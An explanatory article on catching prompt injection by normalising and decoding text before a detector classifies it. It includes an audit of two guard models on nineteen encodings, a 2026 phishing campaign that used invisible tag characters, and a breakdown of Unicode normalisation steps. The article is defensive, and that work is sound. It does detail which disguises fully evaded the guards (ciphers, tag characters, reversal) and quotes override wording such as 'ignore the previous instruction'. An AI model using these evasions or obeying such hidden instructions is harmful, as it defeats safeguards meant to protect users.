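# Detecting prompt injection by normalising and transforming inputs before classification

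## Prompt injection detectors and the different forms of one text

A prompt injection is text that makes a large language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or application. A prompt injection detector is software that examines text before the model acts on it and labels the text as an attack or as benign. An attacker can sometimes get past a detector by changing only the written form of an instruction, such as by encoding it (in Base64, for instance), writing it backwards, or placing invisible characters between the letters. Developers have responded by transforming the input before they classify it, and some systems classify several versions of it. Each version that a detector examines, raw or transformed, is a *view* of the input.

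### Prompt injections and jailbreaks

An application built on a language model usually joins two pieces of text. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses p for the application's own prompt, such as a request to summarise a passage, and d for the accompanying data, here the passage. The model receives p followed by d as one string. If d contains a sentence telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and print some word, nothing in the string marks that sentence as data, and the model may obey it. That sentence is the *payload*, the part of the input that carries the attacker's instruction.

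NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies prompt injection attacks by who carries them out. In a *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the main user of the system and types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer. In an *indirect* one, a third party puts the instructions in a document, web page or other content that the model will later read, and the user is often the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a note from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

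The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022. According to McHugh's *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), a team at the company Preamble found the weakness early and called it command injection, and Simon Willison independently introduced the current name. It alludes to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models offer no such separation, since they use everything in the prompt to predict the next token, so the NCSC thinks the comparison misleads defenders. Detection is one of the remaining partial defences. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection first among the risks of language model applications in 2026 for the third year running, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest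 LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that recorded incidents are still relatively few.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model produce content that it is meant to refuse. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* observes that people often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but Jacob and colleagues distinguish them. They describe a jailbreak as an attack on the model's safety training that does not require an application prompt. An injection, as they define it, subverts the application's prompt and may request something harmless in itself, such as sending an email.

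The definition of prompt injection affects what counts as an error. Jacob and colleagues treat everything a user types into a plain chatbot as free of injections, because users are unlikely to attack themselves. Flagging a jailbreak typed into a chatbot is therefore a false alarm on their benchmark but a correct detection on a jailbreak benchmark, so a detection rate means little unless the task is also reported.

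### Detectors and their error rates

A detector typically checks inputs before they reach the model, passes benign ones on unaltered and blocks the rest. Either the application's developer or the company that serves the model can run it. Jacob and colleagues point out that detection is harder for the company, because its detector must also process an enormous volume of ordinary chat without flagging it.

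The simplest detectors are pattern rules, usually regular expressions that search for wording common in known attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) writes that these rules are fast and have high precision on familiar vocabulary, but miss paraphrases. Munirathinam's open-source detector, prompt-shield (a different system from PromptShield), was tested with only its pattern rules switched on, using 8,276 attack prompts from three public benchmarks. It caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtle indirect injections that lacked such words.

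Small trained classifiers learn from labelled examples instead of using a written list. A typical one is Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. According to Munirathinam, such classifiers handle rewording better than lists do, but they raise a substantial number of false alarms on legitimate questions about prompt injection. A *guard model* is a full language model trained to classify text, for example as safe or unsafe. It may be able to interpret more of what the main model can, but it requires another model run for each input. NIST cautions that attackers can target such detectors too, and that the detectors may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

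*Recall* is the share of attacks that a detector flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so a developer can raise recall by accepting more false alarms. Jacob and colleagues argue for fixing a very low false-positive rate first, because benign traffic greatly outweighs attacks. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are injections, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% raises 999 false alarms, about ten for every attack even if it misses none. At 0.1% it raises about 100. With the threshold set for a 0.1% rate, their own detector caught 65.3% of the injections in their benchmark, and PromptGuard, a prominent earlier classifier, caught 9.4%. Their detector had an advantage because they trained it on data from the same benchmark, but PromptGuard's result still suggests how low recall may be when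 false alarms have to be rare.

### Tokens, and why form matters

Before a classifier or language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into *tokens*, pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each piece with a number. A common word such as "ignore" may be a single token, but the tokeniser will probably cut its Base64 form into several fragments unrelated to the word. Even one *homoglyph*, a character that looks like another but has a different code (such as Cyrillic о for Latin o), changes the numbers while the text looks the same. A classifier that has learnt to associate certain tokens with attacks then receives a sequence that may be rare or absent in its training data. Pattern rules fail because they compare characters, and Base64 and homoglyphs change those characters.

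The protected model receives the same odd tokens, but it is usually much larger, has trained on far more text, and can often interpret them. NIST calls the general weakness mismatched generalisation, where an input falls outside the data that developers used for safety training but within what the model can understand. Its examples include Base64, ROT13 (a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet) and payload splitting, which breaks telltale words into pieces. NIST lists these as jailbreak techniques, and also lists Base64 as a way to hide an indirect prompt injection.

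So the detector and the model it protects may recover different content from the same input. This is the central difficulty for every system that transforms text before classifying it. An audit of two guard models on nineteen encodings measured how much worse detection can get.

McHugh distinguishes concealment aimed at people from concealment aimed at filters. White text on a white background may deceive a recruiter, but a detector that extracts the text from the file gets it in plain letters. Base64 text looks strange to anyone who sees the page, yet a filter that searches only for English attack phrases will miss it.

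### The precedent in network monitoring

Network engineers ran into this problem in the 1990s. An intrusion detection system watches copies of the packets travelling to other machines and searches them for signs of attack, which in many products means looking for a particular string. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed that the monitor and the target could assemble different text from the same packets. In what they called insertion, the monitor accepts a packet that the target discards, so it may read ATXTACK where the target reads ATTACK. In evasion, the monitor discards a packet that the target accepts, and may read ATTCK. Making the monitor stricter reduces insertion but increases evasion, so strictness alone does not solve the problem. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular systems and found all of them vulnerable to both.

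An invisible character inside a word is close to an insertion, because it breaks the detector's pattern match while the model may in effect ignore it.

As a remedy, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a traffic normaliser, a device that rewrites ambiguous incoming packets before they reach the monitor or the target. For example, when two packets cover the same part of a stream but differ in content, the normaliser can overwrite the later one with the content of the earlier, so that both machines read the same thing. They found more than 70 such corrections to make. The remedy works because the target also receives the cleaned stream. A prompt injection detector that cleans only its own copy of a text and passes the original to the model cannot guarantee that both read the same thing.

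Handley and colleagues also discuss an earlier form of checking several views, called bifurcating analysis. When the monitor cannot know how the target will interpret some traffic, it runs one analysis for each possibility. At an old Telnet login, for instance, the key that erases the last character may be Backspace or Delete, so the monitor can follow both readings, one of which must be right. This works when there are few readings, but if every new packet can add another ambiguity, the number of analyses grows exponentially and an attacker can exhaust the monitor's resources.

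The number of possible versions also grows quickly for text, because encodings can be nested. Applying four transformations in any order, up to three layers deep, produces up to 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 transformed versions of a single input. Defenders of language models are also worse off than defenders of networks in that nobody has a complete list of the encodings and misspellings a given model can read, while the interpretations of a network packet depend on software that somebody can inspect.

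### One word in five forms

Consider a detector with one rule, which flags any text containing the word "Ignore". The table gives five ways of writing that word.

| Form | What the detector receives | Does the rule match? | What restores the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Ignore | Yes | Nothing needed |
| Base64 | SWdub3Jl | No | Base64 decoding |
| ROT13 | Vtaber | No | ROT13 a second time |
| Reversed | erongI | No | Reversal |
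| Split by a zero-width character | Ig·nore (the dot stands for the invisible character) | No | Deleting zero-width characters |

Base64 converts each group of three bytes (24 bits) into four printable characters that represent six bits each. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original text, because two shifts of 13 make a full turn of the 26-letter alphabet. A *zero-width character* takes up no visible space, so the last form looks like an ordinary "Ignore" on screen, although the computer stores seven characters instead of six.

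Adding the disguised spelling of each word to the rule would work for ROT13 and reversal, but not for Base64, because the Base64 encoding of a word depends on where the word falls within the groups of three bytes. "Ignore" on its own encodes to SWdub3Jl, but with a single space in front it encodes to IElnbm9yZQ==, which does not contain SWdub3Jl. Decoding the text before matching avoids this problem.

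The transformations in the table are of different kinds. Deleting zero-width characters is a *normalisation*, which replaces different ways of writing the same text with one standard form. It leaves ordinary English sentences unchanged. Base64 and ROT13 call for *decoding*, the reversal of an encoding, which requires knowing or guessing that the text is encoded. Applying ROT13 to the raw word "Ignore" turns it into "Vtaber" and hides an attack that was visible. Reversing plain text also hides an attack. Many innocent strings are valid Base64, including "password", which decodes to six bytes that are not readable text. A sensible decoder therefore checks that its output looks like language before passing it on.

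### Replacing the text or adding a view

The general scheme needs little notation. Let x be the input and let f be the detector's score, higher for text that looks more like an attack. Let T1, T2, …, Tk be the transformations, where T1 leaves the text unchanged, so that T1(x) is the raw view. With a threshold t, the detector flags x if

max( f(T1(x)), f(T2(x)), …, f(Tk(x)) ) ≥ t.

The highest score reaches the threshold exactly when at least one view's score does, so this is the *union rule*, which flags an input if the detector flags any of its views. For a pattern rule, f is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the example above, checking the raw view and the four transformed views catches all five forms of "Ignore". CASCADE, a rule engine that runs on four versions of each input, works this way.

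The alternative is to replace the raw text, so that the detector scores only the transformed version, f(T(x)). This takes less computation and may be enough for a mild normalisation. Once the zero-width characters are removed, for example, the rule matches both the split word and the plain one. But replacement also discards information. Invisible characters in the middle of English words are themselves suspicious, and a detector that receives only the cleaned text cannot take them into account. For ROT13 or reversal, replacement is clearly a mistake, because a detector that receives only the transformed text misses ordinary attacks.

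The application can send the model either the cleaned text or the original. Sending the cleaned text, as the traffic normaliser did for its target, ensures that the model receives what the detector checked, but risks damaging legitimate inputs. Handley and colleagues give an example from networks, where every packet carries a counter that limits how many hops it can make. A normaliser can raise low counters to make sure that packets arrive. This doesn't harm most traffic, but it breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on low counters. Similarly, if an application decoded Base64 before passing text to the model, a programmer who pasted in a Base64 string to ask about it would lose the string in question. Checking the extra views and forwarding the original avoids that harm, but the model may interpret the text in a way that none of the views captured.

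### What extra views cost and what they add

Each additional view is another chance to raise a false alarm. If five views each have a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, a benign input passes all five with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, so the combined false-positive rate is about 4.9%. Without independence, the combined rate can range from 1%, if all five views err on the same inputs, to 5%, if no two views err on the same input.

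Where a real system falls between 1% and 5% depends largely on how often its transformations alter benign text. Most ordinary messages contain no zero-width characters, so the cleaned view is identical to the raw one and adds no errors. A ROT13 view, however, turns every message that contains letters into gibberish. Pattern rules will seldom match it, but a trained classifier's score is harder to predict, so developers have to measure it.

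To guarantee an overall false alarm rate of at most 1%, however much the false alarms from the five views overlap, a developer who treats the views equally must hold each to 0.2%. If the false alarms are independent, the limit rises only to 0.201%. With a separate threshold for each view, the developer could instead allow 0.6% for the raw text and 0.1% for each of the other four. Either way, the detector must raise fewer false alarms on the raw text than if it checked only that view, so it may miss some plain attacks in order to catch disguised ones in the other views. If the overall target is 0.1%, the rate at which Jacob and colleagues evaluated their detector, an equal split allows each view 0.02%, or one false alarm in 5,000 benign inputs.

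False-positive rates that low are difficult to measure. Munirathinam added a detector that used a different algorithm rather than another view of the text, though false alarms accumulate in a similar way. It produced no new false positives on the 56 benign samples of one prompt injection dataset. On the 339 samples of NotInject, a set of harmless queries that contain words common in attacks, it produced ten, raising the false-positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%. NotInject is deliberately difficult, so the higher rate may not hold for everyday traffic, but 56 samples are too few to settle the question. Even 339 samples cannot verify a target of 0.02%, because a single false positive among them is a rate of 0.3%.

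The recall of combined views is not the sum of their separate recalls, because views can catch the same attacks. Suppose that among 100 attacks the raw view catches 60 and a decoded view catches 50, with 45 caught by both. Together they catch 60 + 50 − 45 = 65, so the decoded view adds five. A reversed view that catches only 8 attacks, all missed by the other two, raises the total to 73 and so adds more than the decoded view. An *ablation*, a test that removes one component of a system and measures the change, shows how much each view adds, which recall figures for each view alone do not.

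## An audit of two guard models on nineteen encodings

A detection rate on encoded attacks shows how many a detector misses, but not why. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate two possible explanations for a guard model's misses. The guard may never have recovered the harmful content from the encoded text (*unread*), or it may have recovered the content and still answered "safe", failing to apply its safety policy (*unenforced*).

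The two failures call for different repairs. Safety training adjusts a guard's verdict on content it already represents, so more of it will not help with a Base64 string that the guard cannot decode. Another program has to decode the string first. For example, in *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) put a Base64 decoder in front of a small classifier of harmful prompts, and the combination caught every Base64 prompt in their test. If the guard recovers the content but gives the wrong verdict, a decoder would add no information, and a developer can instead change the verdict by training the guard on such cases.

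### The guards and the prompts

Both guards in the audit are open models that classify harmful content. Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. According to its model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, it generates a verdict of safe or unsafe and, if the text is unsafe, lists which of 14 hazard categories, such as violent crimes or privacy, apply. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024, *WildGuard*) trained WildGuard, which has about 7 billion parameters, on about 87,000 examples, including jailbreaks that they built from tactics found in real conversations with chatbots.

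Neither guard is a prompt injection detector. An injected instruction can be harmless in itself, so "safe" may be the correct label for it. The audit's figures therefore measure only harmful-content filtering. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial and open detectors that do target prompt injections or jailbreaks. All six missed some altered attacks, and in some cases detection fell to zero.

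The prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public collection that pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a benign request on the same topic. Zhang and colleagues ran all 200 in plain text and then in each of 19 encodings. Twelve of these are ciphers or byte encodings, among them Base64, hexadecimal, Morse code and ROT13. Two reverse the order of the characters or words. The other five alter the characters themselves, using homoglyphs, zero-width characters, full-width letters (the wide forms used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters), combining marks (accents and similar signs added to a letter) and tag characters (an invisible set in Unicode). A short sentence before each encoded prompt named the encoding but did not ask the guard to decode it.

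### What the guards blocked

In plain text, Llama Guard 3 blocked 98 of the 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked 99. On the twelve ciphers and byte encodings, Llama Guard 3 blocked 2 of the 100 prompts in ROT13 and none in the other eleven, while WildGuard blocked none at all. Neither model blocked any prompts when the characters were in reverse order or when tag characters replaced the text. With 100 prompts, a count of zero is compatible with a true block rate of up to about 4%.

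Block rates were mostly much higher on the other five encodings. The table gives the number of prompts each guard blocked out of 100.

| Form of the prompt | Llama Guard 3, harmful | Llama Guard 3, benign | WildGuard, harmful | WildGuard, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 | 23 | 99 | 45 |
| Homoglyphs | 92 | 39 | 75 | 23 |
| Zero-width characters | 83 | 29 | 71 | 23 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 29 | 73 | 29 |
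| Full-width letters | 85 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Combining marks | 79 | 42 | 25 | 5 |

The benign prompts are deliberately close in topic to the harmful ones, so the plain-text false-positive rates of 23% and 45% are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. Reversing the word order leaves each word intact, and Zhang and colleagues include it as a control rather than a real disguise. Llama Guard 3 still detected a third fewer harmful prompts in this condition.

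Full-width letters produced the largest difference between the guards. Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 of the harmful prompts written this way, while WildGuard blocked no full-width text at all. But Llama Guard 3 also blocked 53 of the benign full-width prompts, more than twice as many as in plain text, so part of its 85 must come from a tendency to block full-width text whatever the content. With only two guards, the audit cannot show whether the difference comes from the underlying models, the training data or the training objective. The cause may not matter much to a developer, because standard Unicode normalisation turns full-width letters into ordinary ones before the guard receives them.

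Many tests of encoded attacks omit benign prompts, which can make a model that refuses almost everything look safe. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a companion paper on chat models. When prompts were written in homoglyphs, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 99 of 100 harmful prompts and 99 of 100 benign ones, so its refusals no longer depended on what the prompt asked for. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91 harmful prompts and 30 benign ones, yet Llama would appear slightly safer if only harmful prompts were tested. Llama Guard 3 separated the two kinds of prompt better than the Llama chat model did, blocking 92 harmful and 39 benign prompts.

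### Looking for the content inside the guard

A guard can return the verdict "safe" because it failed to read the encoded content or because it read the content but did not enforce its policy, and block rates cannot distinguish these two failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined the guards' internal computations. A language model holds a long list of numbers, called a *vector*, for every token and updates it layer by layer. For each guard, they recorded the vector at the input to each of its 32 layers for two tokens: the last token of the encoded prompt, and the last token of the guard's whole input, which also includes its fixed instructions. This produced 64 vectors for each prompt.

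Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models represent the harmfulness of a request mainly at its last token, and the decision to refuse mainly at the last token of the whole input. This is a reason to look at both tokens. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place. This resembles an unenforced policy, but the finding is about chat models, not guards.

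To find out whether a vector contains information about harmfulness, researchers can train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. For a vector h, the probe's score is

s = w · h + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts tend to score above zero and benign ones below. The audit used probes as follows:

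1. Run the 200 plain-text prompts through the guard and record the 64 vectors for each.
2. At each of the 64 locations, train a probe to separate the harmful prompts from the benign ones.
3. Run the same 200 prompts in one of the encodings, and apply the probes to the new vectors without retraining them.
4. In the same run, compare the scores that the guard gives to its "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which yields its verdict.

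The probes have to stay unchanged in step 3 because a probe trained on encoded text could learn patterns in the encoded characters themselves. A probe trained on plain text alone should work on encoded text only if the guard represents the two similarly.

Zhang and colleagues measured the probe's success by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For each encoding, they took the highest AUROC among the 64 locations.

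### Controls for length, undecodable text and memorised prompts

The highest of 64 AUROC values will usually exceed 0.5 by luck. A common safeguard is to shuffle the "harmful" and "benign" labels many times, find the highest AUROC after each shuffle, and accept the real value only if fewer than 5% of the shuffles match it. By this standard, the probe detected harmful content on 17 of the 19 encodings in Llama Guard 3 and on 12 in WildGuard. Most of these detections turned out to be spurious. Taken at face value, they would have suggested that the guards decoded the attacks and still let them through, since the guards had blocked almost nothing on most of these encodings.

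One problem was that the harmful prompts were longer, averaging 86.0 characters against 73.8 for the benign ones, so ranking prompts by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654. The difference remains after encoding, so a probe that has picked up on length can appear to decode a cipher. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test but shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length. The shuffled data then had about the same length difference as the real data, so length alone could no longer produce a pass. Only six encodings passed for Llama Guard 3 and seven for WildGuard.

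Some of these still looked doubtful, because there was probably no decoded content to find. A guard returns only verdicts and can't write out a decoded message, so Zhang and colleagues asked the general-purpose model underlying each guard to do it instead. Llama 3.1 8B never recovered a prompt in 12 of the 19 encodings, and Mistral 7B, the model underlying WildGuard, never did in 14. If the guards share these limits, any AUROC above 0.5 on those encodings must come from something other than decoded content. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a minimum AUROC equal to the average on the undecodable encodings plus two standard deviations. Four encodings exceeded it for each guard.

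This control removed the apparent main finding. On a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places, Llama Guard 3 had seemed to represent the harmful content of 77% of prompts while blocking none, but Llama 3.1 8B could not decode any prompts in that cipher.

The final control checked whether the probe was recognising individual prompts rather than their harmfulness, since it had trained on the plain version of each prompt it later scored in encoded form. Zhang and colleagues trained new probes on half of the plain prompts and tested them on encoded versions of the other half, with 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. For Llama Guard 3, full-width letters no longer passed, with an average AUROC of 0.706 against a recalculated minimum of 0.707. That gap is far too small to show that the content was absent, and the researchers treat the case as unresolved.

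| Controls applied | Llama Guard 3, encodings accepted | WildGuard, encodings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling test | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffling among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Minimum from undecodable encodings added | 4 | 4 |
| Separate prompts for training and testing added | 3 | 4 |

The sentence that names the encoding might by itself cause a guard to block, so the block rates needed a separate check. WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 benign plain-text prompts that carried this sentence, but only 25 of the harmful prompts written with combining marks. Its blocks on that encoding are therefore poor evidence that it recognised harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues dropped the result. They kept the results for homoglyphs, zero-width characters and reversed words for both guards.

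Earlier work supports this caution. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts and measured accuracies above 98% on prompts from the same datasets. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, the probes detected fewer than half. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the familiar data, which suggests that the probes had learned wording more than meaning. The matched topics in JailbreakBench reduce this risk for the audit, but the audit's probes were trained and tested on one collection, so they may still depend partly on phrasing typical of the harmful half.

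### Harmful content that the guards represented but did not block

To count individual failures, Zhang and colleagues treated a harmful prompt as represented if its probe score exceeded those of 75% of the benign prompts in the same encoding. With zero-width characters, Llama Guard 3 represented but did not block about 8 in 100 harmful prompts, and WildGuard about 7. These counts were 17 and 23 before the researchers separated training prompts from test prompts. In 95% of the random splits, the new counts fell between 2 and 16 for Llama Guard 3 and between 2 and 14 for WildGuard. With homoglyphs, the counts were about 3 and 4 in 100, and their ranges included zero.

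The zero-width result is the audit's evidence for an unenforced policy, and it looks weaker for WildGuard than for Llama Guard 3. At the 75% threshold, a quarter of benign prompts also count as represented. WildGuard let through 29 of the 100 harmful zero-width prompts. If the probe scored these no higher than benign prompts, it would still count about seven as represented, and the measured figure is 6.8. Llama Guard 3 let through 17, of which the probe would count about four by the same reasoning, but the measured figure is 8.1. Zhang and colleagues treat both measured figures as lower bounds because a probe that has not seen the test prompts tends to miss some content. That is reasonable, but it does not account for the probe's false positives.

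For zero-width characters, it makes little practical difference whether a guard fails to read the disguised prompt or reads it and fails to block it. Once a program deletes the characters, the guard receives something close to the plain prompt, and both guards blocked at least 98% of plain prompts. The distinction matters more for disguises that a developer has not anticipated, because no cleaning step will be in place for them.

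The guards don't seem to block encoded text merely because it looks strange, since they let through ciphers such as hexadecimal and Morse code, which look very strange. Zhang and colleagues also searched for prompts that a guard had blocked even though the probe found no harmful content. They found at most 1 in 100 for each of the six remaining combinations of guard and encoding, but they used a lenient threshold and probes that had already seen the prompts. With the 75% threshold and separate test prompts, the count rose to between 7 and 26, so the probe adds little to the evidence from the ciphers. Llama Guard 3's many false alarms on full-width text do suggest that unusual characters sometimes push it towards "unsafe".

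Even a sound positive result from a probe shows only a correlation. According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a main limitation of the method is that a probe can extract information the model does not use. Harmful content may therefore be present in a guard's vectors without affecting its verdict. The word "unenforced" suggests that the guard took the content into account and let it pass, which the audit does not establish.

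Researchers can test this by removing the information that the probe found and checking whether the verdict changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the calculation for a probe with weights w:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w.

The new vector h′ has no component in the direction of w, so the probe's weighted sum is zero for every prompt. If the guard then passes prompts that it used to block, its verdict probably depended on the removed component. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues plan to run this experiment next.

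The cipher results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues classify the ciphers as *unmeasured* rather than undecoded, because their probe computes one weighted sum at one location and could miss content that is present in a more complicated form or at a token they did not examine. If the guards share the limits of the models they are built on, however, they more likely failed to decode most of the ciphers. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports that none of its four chat models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, could read Base64. A guard of that size may therefore miss content that the larger model it protects can read.

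## Invisible and look-alike characters: the 2026 phishing wave and Unicode normalisation

Both guard models in the audit let through every harmful prompt written in tag characters, an invisible set in Unicode. In February 2026 the same characters began to appear in more than a million phishing emails a day. Microsoft's *ASCII smuggling* (2026) describes how researchers found this campaign while looking for prompt injections, though it was unrelated to language models.

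Unicode gives every character a number, written in base 16 after "U+". The tag characters occupy U+E0000 to U+E007F, and most of them are copies of ordinary keyboard characters. U+E0041, for example, corresponds to A, which is U+0041. According to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, tag characters originally marked the language of a text. Software receives them like any other characters, but most fonts do not draw them, so an attacker can write a whole message that a person will not see. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling. In 2024, Cisco's *Understanding and mitigating Unicode tag prompt injection* warned that people who copy shared prompts from websites could paste hidden instructions into their own chat sessions.

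### How Microsoft found the campaign

The first version of Microsoft's rule matched any email that contained a tag character. It repeatedly matched legitimate messages with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emoji contain tag characters. After the researchers excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches came from security gateways, mailbox providers and people testing or forwarding text with tag characters.

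On 8 February the rule fired on about 21,000 messages, and on 9 February on more than 1.3 million. Weekday counts in the first phase ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million, and by late March they had fallen by roughly 80%. Sending almost stopped at weekends. Heavy use of the tag characters ended after 15 May. The date of the peak is unclear because Microsoft's text gives 26 February and one of its chart captions gives 11 February, as TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word 'funding' in spam* notes. About 96% of the flagged volume came from senders with finance-themed domain names, 148 of them on the first day.

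The messages the researchers sampled contained no hidden instructions. The sender had placed a single invisible tag space inside words such as "funding", so the recipient saw the normal word while a filter received "fun", an extra character and "ding". The extra character defeats a search for "funding" and may confuse a trained classifier. Spammers had long done the same with other characters. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) recorded a steady rise in soft hyphens and word joiners, which are usually invisible too. Tag characters were a less common choice, and a cleaning step written for the more common characters may not remove them.

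TNW concluded that the evasion failed, because more than 99% of the messages triggered layers of Microsoft's filter that did not depend on catching the tag characters. But those layers include the reputation of the sender, the network address and the links, so the figure does not show how well the text classifiers performed. A prompt injection detector often has only the text as input.

Microsoft recommends removing or replacing invisible characters before any keyword or pattern rule runs and before an AI assistant reads the email. It also recommends treating tag characters outside flag emoji as a strong warning sign, since ordinary mail rarely contains them. A system that removes these characters before checking for them loses that sign, so trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* advises scanning the raw text before normalisation and recording how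 many tag characters it contains and where.

### What each normalisation step repairs

Normalising text before matching takes several steps, because each disguise needs its own. The table again uses the example of a detector that flags any text containing "Ignore".

| Disguise | Text after NFKC alone | Step that restores the word |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters (Ｉｇｎｏｒｅ) | Ignore | NFKC |
| Zero-width character or tag space inside the word | Unchanged | Removal of format characters |
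| Whole word in tag characters | Unchanged, and still invisible | Translation of tag characters |
| Cyrillic о in place of Latin o | Unchanged | Table of look-alikes |
| Mixed capitals (iGnOrE) | Unchanged | Lower-casing, with the rule in lower case too |

**NFKC** replaces characters that Unicode lists as variants of other characters with their ordinary forms, then joins letters and accents into single characters where Unicode has them. The developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, gives full-width letters, the single-character ligature ﬁ and bold mathematical letters as examples of what it repairs. NFKC leaves zero-width characters, tag characters and Cyrillic letters alone because Unicode does not list them as variants of anything in the Latin alphabet. It can also change meaning by turning superscripts into ordinary digits, so 10² becomes 102.

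NFKC doesn't remove accents and other combining marks either. To remove them, a program must first separate them from the letters. Removing them turns é into e, which does little harm in English, but some Hindi vowel signs are combining marks, so the same step deletes vowels.

**Removing format characters** means deleting everything in the Unicode category Cf, which includes zero-width spaces and joiners, soft hyphens, word joiners, the marks that control writing direction, and the tag characters. This rejoins words that these characters had split. It doesn't remove variation selectors, which are invisible characters that choose between two appearances of a symbol, because Unicode counts them as combining marks. trackr.live notes that attackers can hide messages in variation selectors too, and that a rule for the tag block alone misses them. It also warns that programs that store text in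 16-bit units, as Java does, may need several passes, because deleting one character can join the two halves of another.

**Translating tag characters** means replacing each one with the keyboard character it copies, by subtracting hexadecimal E0000 from its code point. For example, U+E0049 becomes U+0049, the letter I. This reveals messages hidden in tag characters but leaves other invisible characters unchanged.

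A table of look-alikes replaces letters from other alphabets with the Latin letters they resemble. It undoes only the homoglyphs that it lists.

**Lower-casing and collapsing whitespace** come last. They undo odd capitals and runs of extra spaces, but a word with a single space between its letters stays split, and none of the five steps can repair scrambled letters. Lower-casing also corrupts Base64, which is case-sensitive. The string SWdub3Jl decodes to "Ignore", but swdub3jl does not, so decoding has to happen before this step.

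*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents that make payments. Its prompt injection scanner caught homoglyphs, zero-width characters and full-width letters, but missed instructions written in Base64 or in the percent codes used in web addresses, which need to be decoded first. The paper reports these results as ticks and dashes, so we can't tell how reliably the scanner catches each disguise.

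### Deleting tag characters and translating them

Tag characters need two different treatments, which must produce separate outputs. In the first row below, a tag space splits the word "Ignore", as in the phishing campaign. In the second row, an ordinary phrase precedes a message written entirely in tag characters.

| Input | Tag characters deleted | Tag characters translated |
|---|---|---|
| Ig⟨tag space⟩nore | Ignore | Ig nore |
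| Lunch menu. ⟨"Ignore" in tag characters⟩ | Lunch menu. | Lunch menu. Ignore |

Deleting the characters exposes the first attack but erases the second, while translating them exposes the second but leaves a real space in the middle of the first. A detector that checks both versions under the union rule catches both attacks.

The erasure is dangerous if the application sends the original text to the model, because the detector has approved only "Lunch menu." and the model also receives the erased instruction.

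The order of operations also matters, because tag characters are format characters (category Cf) and a program that removes those first has no tags left to translate. Both versions should therefore start from the raw text. One deletes every format character, and the other translates the tag characters before deleting the remaining format characters. Each then goes through NFKC, the look-alike table and lower-casing. The two results differ only when a text contains tag characters, which in legitimate text are nearly always part of a flag. The Welsh flag, for example, is encoded as a black flag followed by the tag letters "gbwls" and an end marker, so translation adds a meaningless "gbwls" to the text unless the program skips known flags.

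Translation works because the code is public and fixed. A fixed translation will not reveal a message that an attacker writes in a private code of zero-width characters, but such messages tend to be conspicuous in the raw text. In one test, a 12-character instruction took up 96 zero-width characters.

### Why a look-alike table is hard to use

The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of about 6,500 characters and the characters they resemble. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) uses it to decide whether two strings could be mistaken for each other. For text that runs from left to right, a program converts each string to what the standard calls a *skeleton*:

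1. Separate accented letters into letters and marks.
2. Delete invisible characters.
3. Replace every remaining character with the representative of its look-alike group.
4. Separate letters and marks again.

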